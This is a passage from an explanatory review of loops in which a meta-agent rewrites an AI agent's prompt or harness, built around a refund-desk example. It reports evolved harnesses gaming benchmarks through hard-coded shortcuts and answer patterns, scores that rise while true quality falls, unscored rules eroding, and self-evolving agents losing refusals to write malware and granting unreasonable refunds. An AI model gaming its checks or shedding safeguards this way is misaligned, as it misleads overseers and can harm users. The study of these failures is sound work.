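The shop would pay for a better harness once, while parallel sampling would make every future ticket five times as expensive. This difference favours the loop only if the new harness works on future tickets. Wang and colleagues checked this by evolving harnesses on 45 tasks, choosing among them on 10 more and testing the winners on the remaining 34. The average on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the harnesses were evolved. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

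With 34 test tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points, though a large general improvement should have been visible. It also tested only one evolution method, AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), with its search for existing harnesses in outside sources switched off.

Results were much better on games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar visual games. Harness scaling raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2, relative gains of about 80% over sequential refinement. On five games and simulators from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the relative gain averaged 11%. Wang and colleagues think games suit the method because they are hard and unfamiliar and provide plenty of detailed feedback.

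The agent developed a separate harness while playing each game and was scored on that same game, so these gains are not evidence about held-out tasks. Much of the improvement came from new tools, such as one that compares successive frames. When the agent could rewrite only its memory, which is closer to changing a prompt, the ARC-AGI-3 scores were 59.3 and 25.9.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

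A held-out test can show that a gain carries over to new tasks, but not why. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to trace each gain to its source. They studied 25 combinations of model, benchmark and optimizer, using Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE. In 21 of them, the score on the search tasks rose by a statistically significant amount.

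For each of the 21, they built two more versions of the agent. One was the original harness with as much computation as the evolved harness used. If the evolved harness called the model ten times per task, for example, the original might also run ten times and take a majority vote. The other was the evolved harness with its shortcuts disabled, meaning any rule that exploited a pattern peculiar to the benchmark. An analysis agent proposed both versions and a person reviewed them. With S as the score on the search tasks, the three parts of the gain are:

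- Overfitting: O = S(evolved) − S(evolved, shortcuts disabled)
- Extra computation: T = S(original, matched computation) − S(original)
- Remainder: G = S(evolved, shortcuts disabled) − S(original, matched computation)

Suppose the original harness scores 40 and the evolved one scores 80, a gain of 40 points. If the original scores 50 when given more computation, then extra computation accounts for 10 of those points. If the evolved harness drops to 60 without its shortcuts, then overfitting accounts for another 20. The remaining 10 points are not explained by either.

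On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Together they accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 cases.

The most extreme case involved ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The task agent was a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the meta-agent was the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and success on the search tasks rose from zero to 100%. The new code never called the task agent's model. Instead, it matched the wording of each chore against fixed patterns, looked up where objects usually are, and followed set procedures, such as taking an object to the fridge to cool it. Ding and colleagues classed the whole gain as overfitting.

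This program also won 93.3% of the held-out games, because those games followed the same rules. That is a good result for someone who only wants to win this game, since the program needs no language model. But it is not evidence that the small model became better at household tasks, and the program could break if someone phrased a chore differently.

LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about advanced mathematics, had a different flaw. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option said that another listed answer is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and that option was always right. All three optimizers found this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code to detect the option, while SkillOpt and AHE wrote instructions for the model to favour it. The test set had the same pattern, so held-out scores rose too. With Meta-Harness and the smallest model, the agent correctly answered all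 53 test questions containing the option, but only 22 of the other 71.

SkillOpt is the most relevant of the three for prompt rewriting because it edits only text. It made a significant difference in three of its six settings:

| Benchmark and model | Gain on search tasks | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 46.2 points | 44% | 0% | 56% |
| LiveMath, Qwen3.5-4B | 45.7 points | 88% | 0% | 12% |
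| SWE-bench (software repair), Qwen3-4B | 10.4 points | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Text edits could not add calls to the model here, so the figures for extra computation are zero. The edits still overfit, but on ALFWorld the overfitting share was 44%, compared with 93% when Meta-Harness rewrote code for the same model. Three cases are too few to show that text overfits less than code.

The remainder is an upper limit on real improvement, because it can include shortcuts that the reviewers missed and luck on the search tasks, whose scores the loop used to choose the harness. In two SWE-bench settings with Meta-Harness, the whole gain fell into the remainder, yet the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Choosing the harness by validation score improved the held-out result in 10 of 16 Meta-Harness settings and worsened it in 6.

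### When to expect a gain

Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, adapt a standard idea from learning theory to explain what limits these loops. Let R be an agent's expected loss, for example how often it breaks a user's preferences. Call the best harness of the permitted kind c*, the one that best fits the available feedback ĉ, and the one the loop actually produces c̃. Then

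R(c̃) − R(ideal) = [R(c*) − R(ideal)] + [R(ĉ) − R(c*)] + [R(c̃) − R(ĉ)]

The three brackets are the approximation error, the generalization error and the optimization error.

Approximation error is the error that no permitted change can fix. Gan and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 preferences to follow in simulated phone apps. When the prompt said that messages should end with the user's first name, violations fell from 100% to zero. When the prompt asked for a running total of payments, the agent still got it wrong 44% of the time. Using code to keep the total brought violations to zero.

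*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) makes a similar distinction between faults a prompt can fix, such as a misread output format, and limits it cannot, such as missing knowledge or too little room to answer. Four optimizers produced no significant gain with a strong reasoning model, qwen3.8-flash. On a set of hard science questions, GEPA ran 28 rounds without accepting any rewrite. Most of the paper's other comparisons used only 20 held-out examples, so they could have missed small gains. GEPA did help gpt-6 on a financial analysis task where the paper's more constrained search had found no improvement, so the room for improvement doesn't depend on the task alone.

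Generalization error comes from learning too much from too little. In Gan and colleagues' simplified model, the loop spreads n pieces of feedback evenly over L rules, and each piece is right with probability ½ + γ. The expected generalization error is then at most

L exp(−2γ² ⌊n / L⌋)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 100 pieces of feedback that are each right 90% of the time, the limit is below 1% for five rules but 41% for ten. For 20 rules it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, but it explains why each extra rule needs its own evidence.

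The wording of a rule matters too. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use the fact that some prompts are far more natural than others. If P(p) is the probability a language model assigns to the text of prompt p, a standard bound on its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

true error ≤ training error + √((−ln P(p) + ln(m/δ)) / 2m)

for m training examples. An unlikely prompt gets a bigger penalty because there are many more unlikely prompts to choose from, and some will fit the examples by accident. The probabilities must come from a source that has not seen those examples.

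In a small test on classifying hateful comments, optimizing for accuracy alone produced a long prompt asking about prejudice, group characteristics and intent. Its error was 8.7% in training and 14.1% on the test. The shorter prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a higher training error, 13.1%, but a lower test error, 11.2%. The short prompt had a guaranteed maximum error of 46.8%, which is very loose for a yes-or-no question, while the long prompt had no meaningful guarantee.

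Optimization error remains when a good prompt exists but the loop doesn't find it. Gan and colleagues ran several update methods for 24 interactions. The agent broke the user's preferences 88% of the time with no memory of them, and 7% of the time with a full written description. ACE, the method that edits separate entries, finished near 48%. The comparison is a little unfair because, for two of the five preferences, the feedback identified the faulty field but didn't include the required format, and more rounds could not supply it.

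For the shop, an instruction to answer yes or no in the first sentence would probably produce a lasting gain. The model can already do it, many tickets support it, and the fault is obvious in the traces. A limit on each customer's total refunds would work better as code. A rule about one unusual warranty claim might be correct, but a single ticket is poor evidence for changing how the agent treats everyone else.

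## How does the prompt change over many rounds?

Repeated rewriting usually makes a prompt longer, mostly by adding rules for particular failures. The score tends to rise in the first few rounds and then level off, and some later rewrites undo earlier gains. The agent can also get steadily worse at its real job even though every round passes the loop's own test.

### Growth through narrow rules

*Agents are Bad at Writing Agents* describes how this growth began in the prompt of a tool that writes README files, the introductory documents of software projects. Claude rewrote the prompt until a set of automatic checks passed. One check looked for commands that a particular project's README should contain, such as "npm i", which installs packages for JavaScript projects. When the check failed, Claude added the rule "You MUST include npm i". The check then passed, but the rule is wrong for projects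 in other languages. After several such patches, the tool's developer threw the prompt away and wrote a rule asking for install instructions that suit the project's technology. The new rule passed the same check.

This is one developer's anecdote, but the same thing can happen in any loop that learns from small batches. The surest way to fix a failed case is to add a rule that names it. The next batch has different failures, which lead to another rule. Deleting an old rule seldom raises the score on the current batch, so old rules tend to stay.

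Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, express the problem as a product:

inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

A rule's scope is its average relevance across the inputs the prompt should handle. In a counting task, "list each item before giving the total" has a wide scope, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables has a narrow one. A 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 20. If the prompt grows to 400 tokens and its average scope falls to 0.3, its inefficiency rises to 280.

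Nobody can measure scope exactly, so TextReg relies on a language model's estimates. It adds three steps to a TextGrad-style loop:

1. Before each rewrite, a model sorts the criticism into general rules, patches for single cases and remarks about style. It keeps only the general rules. A running list records how often each rule has come up, and a recurring rule gets more credit.
2. After the rewrite, the system compares the new prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, the system writes advice to compress it. If a model judges that the rules have become narrower, the advice is to generalize them.
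3. The next rewrite must still make the correction the task needs. It follows the advice on length and scope only where this doesn't weaken the correction.

Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven. They compared TextReg with TextGrad and with REVOLVE, a related method that also tracks how the answers change between rounds. The table follows the prompts on the seven-object puzzles, averaged over two kinds of puzzle and two small models:

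| Round | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 tokens, 42.0% | 41 tokens, 42.0% | 41 tokens, 42.0% |
| 3 | 246 tokens, 43.0% | 98 tokens, 45.4% | 135 tokens, 47.5% |
| 6 | 264 tokens, 42.3% | 121 tokens, 42.2% | 139 tokens, 48.6% |
| 9 | 289 tokens, 43.2% | 128 tokens, 44.0% | 152 tokens, 48.1% |
| 12 | 351 tokens, 39.8% | 131 tokens, 43.9% | 160 tokens, 47.0% |

TextGrad's prompt grew more than eightfold, mostly in the first three rounds, and ended up slightly worse than the starting prompt. On new three-object puzzles, however, TextGrad's prompts beat the starting prompts by 1.2 points for one kind of puzzle and 5.3 for the other. Testing only on held-out tasks of the same difficulty would therefore have shown just the improvement. Length alone doesn't explain the results, since REVOLVE's prompts were shorter than TextReg's but less accurate.

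Part of TextReg's advantage comes from extra computation, since it calls the meta-agent's model about twice as often as TextGrad does. Across the five- and seven-object tests with four models, TextReg averaged about 60% and TextGrad about 53%. When TextGrad got a similar number of calls, which it used to choose among eight rewrites in each round, it reached about 58%, closing two-thirds of the gap. TextReg also scored about two points lower than TextGrad on the three-object puzzles themselves.

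Prompts can grow much more than this. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) optimized 148 separate requests that contained precise instructions, such as a minimum number of sentences. TextGrad's versions averaged 14.7 times the original length. For one request, TextGrad produced a 4,002-character prompt and PrefPO a 350-character one. GPT-4o satisfied the instructions in every run with either prompt.

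PrefPO compares the outputs of two prompts and rewrites only the one that did worse. Its prompts averaged 4.7 times the original length. Not rewriting the same prompt every time may have limited this growth by giving additions less chance to accumulate. Telling the meta-agent to make minimal changes cut the ratio to 2.2. With the minimal version, 75.7% of the requests succeeded in all 20 runs, compared with 82.4% for ordinary PrefPO and 84.5% for TextGrad. These differences are uncertain because there were only 148 requests, but some of the added text may have been useful.

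### Sudden loss of detail

A meta-agent that rewrites all of a long prompt in each round can also lose most of it in a single rewrite, which Zhang and colleagues call "context collapse". They give an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a language model rewrites a text of strategies and code as the agent works. At step 60 the text had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the text had 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% scored by an agent with no such text.

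When a model has to reproduce a very long text with a few changes, it may summarize the text instead. The next rewrite starts from the summary, so the loop cannot recover the lost details unless it has kept the old version. The published example is a single case, and the text was a store of notes rather than a list of instructions. But GEPA's meta-agent also returns a complete new prompt each time, so it could lose details in the same way. An acceptance rule would probably catch a drop of nearly ten points, but it would miss the loss of a rule about customs forms if none of the shop's validation tickets mentioned customs.

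Prompts can gradually become short and generic over several rounds, a problem Zhang and colleagues call brevity bias. They cite earlier work on generating software tests, where the loops kept producing nearly the same sentence, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

ACE avoids both problems because it edits separate entries and never asks a model to reproduce the whole text. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, one for how often it helped and one for how often it did harm. An update works like this:

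1. The task agent attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. A second model call reads the trace and extracts lessons.
3. A third call turns the lessons into a few new or changed entries.
4. Ordinary program code merges these into the list and leaves the other entries alone.

The system also periodically compares entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates. This limits repetition but not the number of narrow rules, because rules about different odd cases aren't duplicates.

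Zhang and colleagues accept long prompts, arguing that language models do better with detailed material and can pick out what is relevant. This is nearly the opposite of TextReg's premise. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the disagreement. An agent in AppWorld needs many separate facts about many apps, while a puzzle about swapped objects needs one good procedure. The shop's agent needs both policies for particular products and a few general rules for answering customers.

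Some meta-agents have instructions that explicitly favour growing the prompt. In *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), the meta-agent must leave the working parts of a prompt alone, make "surgical edits" and add strategies for specific kinds of failure from round to round. These rules protect against collapse, but the instructions also include the claim that more specific strategies generalize better, which the TextReg experiments give good reason to doubt.

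### Plateaus

Most of the improvement tends to come early. PrefPO reached 90% of its final score within the first five of its fifteen rounds. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, repeatedly rewrote its own instruction. The first rewrite produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, where a figure above 100% means that later rounds reduced the gain. Only 7% of later rewrites in one setting and 20% in another improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

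This makes sense if the first rewrite fixes problems that affect every answer, such as a missing output format. The remaining failures would be rarer and differ from one another, or the model couldn't avoid them whatever the prompt said. Each new rule would then help less than the earlier ones but be about as likely to do harm.

The loop's own score can keep rising by luck when the prompt is no longer improving. The same study restarted the loop from an instruction that was already good and ran it for 20 rounds on two text-classification benchmarks. When the loop used 16 examples to compare instructions, it reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first benchmark and didn't change on the second. With 256 examples, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

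Charts of the best score so far can add to this impression, because the line can never fall. *Parthenon Law* (2026) ran a loop that rewrote the harness of a legal agent, using its ten hardest tasks. The scores of successive candidates swung by several points and never settled. The loop kept only improvements that passed an audit, and its best score rose in steps from 45.3% to 55.8%. The paper interprets the jumps as a sign that an edit has supplied a missing check or procedure. That may be right, but on ten tasks a lucky run would produce the same shape.

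### Conflicting rules and rollbacks

Two rules can each fix real failures and still conflict. Suppose curt replies annoyed customers in one batch of support tickets, so the meta-agent adds a rule to explain every decision. In the next batch, customers missed the answer in long replies, so it adds a rule to reply in one sentence. If the meta-agent has no record of why it added the first rule, it can go back and forth between the two, and each change can pass a test on the small batch that prompted it.

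The meta-agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* ran into such a conflict on HotpotQA, where an answer must match the reference exactly. One rule told the task agent to use full names, and another told it not to repeat nouns from the question. For a question about which river flows past a city, "Hudson River" follows the first rule and breaks the second. The meta-agent noted the conflict in a file of lessons that it kept throughout the run. After the software compressed the meta-agent's conversation, the note kept the meta-agent from trying the same idea again. Since the note prevented a reversal, the case doesn't show how often loops without a memory go in circles. Removing the memory lowered the final test score from 53.3% to 48.1% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and from 52.0% to 49.3% on competition maths.

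A record of earlier versions also lets the meta-agent undo a bad change precisely. On Terminal-Bench, the meta-agent's third prompt scored 63.6% on validation. The fourth added three refinements at once and scored three points lower, although its training results had looked encouraging. A three-point drop can easily be noise, since in the HotpotQA run an unchanged prompt scored 4.2 points lower when the meta-agent validated it again. But on Terminal-Bench the meta-agent also found a cause, a new and narrower search command that missed files the old one had found. It restored the exact text of the third prompt and added back one sentence about formatting. The resulting prompt scored 71.2%, the best of the run.

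*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* builds this kind of diagnosis into the loop. Its meta-agent must work out which of its earlier edits broke or repaired which tasks, then keep the useful edits and revert or fix the others. The loop saves every version and ends by choosing the one with the best validation score, so a bad last round does no damage.

In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, the meta-agent switched to simpler prompts on competition maths on the basis of thin evidence. Adding advice on particular areas of maths had raised training accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy was 50.2%, against 51.1% for the starting prompt. The task agent attempted each of the 45 validation problems five times, so the difference was two correct answers out of 225. After 16 candidates, the meta-agent wrote a new prompt that left out the additions it blamed for overfitting, and submitted it without validating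 it. This prompt scored 52.0% on the test, against 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score, a difference of four answers in 150. The run shows that a meta-agent with a memory can change its whole approach, but it is weak evidence that simplifying the prompt helped.

### Which edits help on which tasks

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns across many runs. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy. For each pair, they recorded what the edit had added and how accuracy changed. They then compared edits that added a certain feature with edits that didn't, giving more weight to some pairs so that the two groups had similar starting prompts. After correction for the number of comparisons, four associations remained:

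| What the edit added | Kind of task | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential, such as joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points |
| Encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Maths | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic, such as true-or-false expressions | −8.3 points |

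A plausible explanation for the last result is that a model told to be brief may skip reasoning steps it needs. The result suggests that the shop's 100-word limit could make replies worse on tickets that need careful reasoning. A meta-agent that detected this would have a reason to remove the limit.

These figures don't establish causes. One edit often changes several things, and an optimizer may add reminders because a prompt is already doing badly. The maths result comes mostly from one benchmark, MultiArith, where edits with reminders did 27.7 points worse in an unadjusted comparison. On GSM8K the difference was only 1.9 points. The maths prompts also started at about 97% accuracy, so their scores could fall much further than they could rise.

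The analysis doesn't support a simple rule against long prompts either. On sequential tasks, redundant material was associated with lower accuracy, but a higher word count was associated with a gain of 9.7 points. Gong and Wen present word count as support for their finding about redundancy, although the two results point in opposite directions on these tasks. A better reading is that length is a poor measure of redundancy. The same kind of edit may also help with one type of task and hurt another, which would make conflicts more likely when one prompt has to serve both.

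### Drift despite a sound test in every round

Even if each accepted prompt scores better than the last, the final prompt is guaranteed to be better than the first only if the test measures true quality and is never wrong.

Errors from chance add up over the rounds. If each round has a 5% chance of accepting a worse prompt, and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 20 rounds is 64%. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, give an acceptance rule like Hamm and Zhang's, but for a whole run. With K candidates per round, T rounds and m validation tasks, the measured gain must exceed

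√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

The error probability δ now covers the whole run instead of a single decision. With one candidate per round, 20 rounds and 95% confidence, a margin of ten points requires about 1,200 tasks per round. The tasks must be new each round, so the run needs about 24,000 in total. Most loops reuse one validation set, so their later prompts depend partly on earlier results on that set, and the guarantee doesn't apply to these loops.

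Small permitted losses also add up, as they did for the shop's warranty questions. Wei and colleagues show that the only limit on an agent's loss on an earlier kind of task is the sum of the losses allowed in each later round.

An agent's true score can fall with every update even when chance plays no part and no drop in the measured score is permitted. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a test that runs every task and stops each run at a time limit, and proves that such a test can be completely reliable about the time-limited score. Proposition 2 then constructs a series of updates that each raise that score and lower the true one.

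Suppose the shop tests its agent on six difficult tickets and stops each run after ten tool calls. An unfinished ticket counts as unresolved. The original agent would resolve all six correctly, but it checks everything and needs 15 calls for each. Every update makes the agent fast on one ticket and wrong on another:

| Round | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
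|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The time-limited score goes up for the ticket that became fast but doesn't go down for the one that became wrong, because a slow success and a failure both score zero. In general, with 2k tasks, the time-limited score after i rounds is i and the true score is 2k − i. After k rounds, the time-limited score has risen from 0 to k, while the true score has fallen from 2k to k.

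Real loops commonly meet the two main assumptions. They limit the time or number of steps in a run, and they accept a new version because its score under that limit is higher. The argument doesn't depend on the unrealistic initial score of zero. If the shop adds 94 easy tickets that every version resolves in time, the time-limited score rises from 94 to 97 out of 100 while the true score falls from 100 to 97. The proposition leaves out the noise in real scores, but that noise carries no information about what happens after the limit.

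The series of updates is artificial because Moser and colleagues chose programs that make the true score fall. Their proof therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Still, a meta-agent could produce something similar without intending to cheat. If it reads many traces that stop in the middle of a check, it may tell the task agent to check less, which would speed up some tickets and spoil others.

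In this example, the true score can never fall below the time-limited one, because any ticket the agent resolves correctly in time is also truly resolved. If the score came from a judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers, the true score could fall below the judge's score.

Moser and colleagues recommend a short limit in ordinary rounds and an occasional test with a longer one. If the shop allowed 15 calls, it would see the score fall from six to five after the first update. It is still unclear how quickly an agent can drift when the meta-agent adapts to the schedule of longer tests. A longer limit reveals only the losses that the short limit was hiding. It would not have exposed the decline of TextGrad's prompts on seven-object puzzles, which Fu and colleagues found only because they tested on harder tasks than the loop had used.

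## What happens to instructions the score does not measure?

The shop's rule about checking the order before promising a refund is an unscored requirement, and following it can lower the resolution rate. A meta-agent that rewrites the prompt to raise the rate could therefore weaken the rule. It might delete the rule, soften it to "check the order if possible", or keep it and add another rule that conflicts with it. Prompt B contains a conflicting rule of this kind, which tells the agent to offer a refund as soon as a customer reports a missing parcel.

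In the most direct test of this worry, requirements about the content of answers mostly survived, but the agent often ignored an instruction about format. Refusals of harmful requests, which depend largely on the model's training, have held up less well in other experiments.

### A preregistered test

In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) set their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs. They used three optimizers, GEPA, TextGrad and MIPROv2, all of which could change only the prompt text. MIPROv2, which comes from DSPy, proposes instructions and learns from small batches which ones are likely to score well. The task agent was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the meta-agent was Claude Sonnet 5.5.

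The tasks were HotpotQA with the paragraphs supplied, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a short passage) and IFEval (requests with precise instructions). For the two question-answering tasks, the starting prompt included these requirements:

- **Format:** reply with a single JSON object, a standard structure that programs can read, and nothing else.
- **Citation (HotpotQA only):** list the titles of the supporting paragraphs, using only titles from the input.
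- **Abstention:** answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain enough information.
- **Length:** keep the answer to 20 words or fewer.

The optimizers received only the exact-match score, the share of questions on which the answer matched the reference. Code checked the other requirements, so the results don't depend on a judge. All the search tasks were answerable, so abstaining always scored zero during the search. The test set also included unanswerable questions.

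Half of the 54 optimization runs used the score alone, and the other half also penalized violations. For each requirement, Han and Kim calculated the net regression by counting the test questions on which the new prompt caused a violation, subtracting those on which it repaired one, and dividing by the total. Running the starting prompt twice produced new violations on at most 0.7% of questions, so ordinary variation between runs was small.

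On HotpotQA, optimizing for the score alone raised exact match by 21 to 34 points, depending on the optimizer. Citation violations rose by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points, and the agent also broke the abstention and length rules more often. All three optimizers met the preregistered criterion for damage to unscored requirements.

The other tasks showed little sign of damage. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%, while abstention violations fell by 2.0 to 5.7 points. On IFEval, the starting prompt already scored 90.8% and optimization barely changed the score, so that task was a weak test.

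### Answers that never arrived

Violations of the citation, abstention and length rules rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs, so Han and Kim looked for a common cause. The new prompts led the agent to write out its reasoning before the JSON object. The experiment limited replies to 200 tokens, so many were cut off before the object appeared. Under the preregistered rules, a reply with no readable object counted as breaking every content requirement that applied to it. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from such replies.

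Han and Kim then ran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Neither this rerun nor the search for a common cause was part of the preregistered plan, but the difference is large:

| HotpotQA result | Token limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
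| No readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable answer | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net citation regression (points) | 200 | – | +22.3 | +41.6 | +10.7 |
| Net citation regression (points) | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Abstained when it should | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| Abstained when it should | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

With the longer limit, citations improved slightly and the agent still followed the length rule. The abstention result is the most relevant to the shop because abstaining, like checking an order, could only lower the score during the search. The agent still abstained about as often as before.

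This is good evidence against a large general loss of unscored requirements, but Han and Kim could have missed smaller losses. They estimate that they could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more. They also tested only one task agent, and each run explored at most ten prompts.

The format instruction fared worse. Even with 1,024 tokens, the agent put reasoning before the JSON object in 26% to 62% of replies, compared with 2.7% under the starting prompt. The starting prompt also had a format problem, because the agent usually wrapped the object in markers that display text as code, but most programs can easily strip those. A strict program would fail on any reply that opens with reasoning, though a tolerant one could still find the object if the reply was complete.

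The program that computed the exact-match score tolerated reasoning in the reply, so reasoning lowered the score only when it pushed the answer past the limit. The same limit applied during the search, but the optimizers still chose these prompts because they scored higher overall. The shop could have the same problem if its chat window cut replies off at 100 words while the judge read them in full. A prompt that made the agent explain its reasoning first might then raise the resolution rate even though some customers never saw the answer.

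Reading the new prompts would probably not have revealed the fault. The key phrase of each requirement remained in the prompt in 61 of 63 cases, but 27 of those 61 showed a regression. The check searched only for that phrase, so it could have missed a rule that the meta-agent had weakened or contradicted elsewhere in the prompt.

Singhal and colleagues found that TextGrad had changed an instruction to write "at least 50" sentences into one to write "exactly 65". Their score measured whether the agent followed such instructions, so the optimizer had a reason to edit them. It has less reason to edit a requirement that isn't scored, although a wrong label can lead a meta-agent to delete a compliance rule.

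### What two gates cost

Han and Kim also tried two acceptance rules, or gates, that took the unscored requirements into account. They wanted a gate to prevent at least half of the new violations while lowering exact match by no more than one point. Neither gate met both criteria on the question-answering tasks.

The selection gate retested the three best prompts from each finished run, adding 50 unanswerable questions, and rejected any prompt with a net regression on any requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimized candidates and returned the starting prompt every time, which erased the whole gain in accuracy. On SQuAD 2.0 it kept an optimized prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match was 50% to 61% instead of 72% to 78%.

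The selection gate was too strict for the amount of data. It could reject a prompt because of one changed answer, and in three HotpotQA runs it rejected even the starting prompt when comparing it with that prompt's own earlier results. The gate did detect a real fault at the 200-token limit, where many replies contained no answer. But it could not distinguish a prompt that made the agent cite badly from one that needed a longer token limit.

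The other gate applied during the search. It gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement and sent the meta-agent a description of the violation. With GEPA, the share of replies in exactly the right format rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, but exact match fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. With TextGrad, correct formatting rose from 63.6% to 78.4%, but exact match fell from 51.7% to 37.7%. Both gated prompts were still far more accurate than the starting prompt. At 1,024 tokens, they still scored 7 and 12 points below the ungated ones. They led to less reasoning before the answer, which may explain part of the loss.

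MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in all six gated question-answering runs. That prompt broke the format rule on more than 90% of questions, so its gated score was close to zero, but Han and Kim did not establish why no alternative replaced it. They describe both gates as simple reference designs, so the failures are weak evidence about how better gates would perform. A designer might also avoid the conflict by giving the JSON object a field for reasoning.

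### Refusals that nobody wrote into the prompt

Designers want some behaviour that they never specify in the prompt. The shop wouldn't tell its agent to refuse to write malware, for example, because it relies on the model's training for that. A loop that measures only task success can damage such behaviour just as it can damage unscored requirements, although the behaviour isn't strictly one of them.

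Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of self-improving agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In two kinds, the memory and workflow agents, the model's weights stayed fixed. The memory agents received lessons or records from earlier tasks as part of their input. The workflow agent used AFlow, which rewrites the code controlling how an agent combines several calls to a model. Both methods change the harness, although a lesson in memory can act much like an extra instruction in the prompt.

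After the agents had practised on ordinary programming tasks, Shao and colleagues gave them 160 requests for malicious code:

| What changed | Model | Programming success | Refusals | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 46.0% → 60.0% | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Memory (AgentNet) | Qwen2.5-72B | not reported | 46.3% → 11.9% | 53.1% → 75.0% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Qwen2.5-72B | 81.6% → 93.3% | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

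The drop in SE-Agent's refusals overstates the rise in working malware. Refusals fell by 45 points and successful attacks rose by 20. The other 25 points were replies that counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks.

The workflow result may have a simple mechanical cause. The original workflow made one attempt at each request, while the new one made three and had a model choose among them. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time independently, and the chooser always preferred code to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, or

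0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

of the time. The observed rate was 5.6%. Three attempts at the same request aren't really independent, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that refusals could collapse without the model becoming more willing to help on any single attempt. Shao and colleagues did find cases in which the chooser picked a more detailed and more harmful program over a safer one.

In another of their experiments, which resembles the shop, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 requests and stored the customer's rating after each. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable until about round 60 and then suddenly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with success. In a related test, an agent given memories hand-written to favour the wrong action refunded a customer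 who had only asked about the exchange policy. Because those memories were deliberately biased, the test shows how an agent can misuse a biased record but not how often such records arise.

A short warning in the prompt helped somewhat. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, without hurting its performance on 50 programming problems. Adding a sentence about safety to the instructions for AFlow's chooser raised the refusal rate only from 5.6% to 13.1%.

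### Is the added text responsible?

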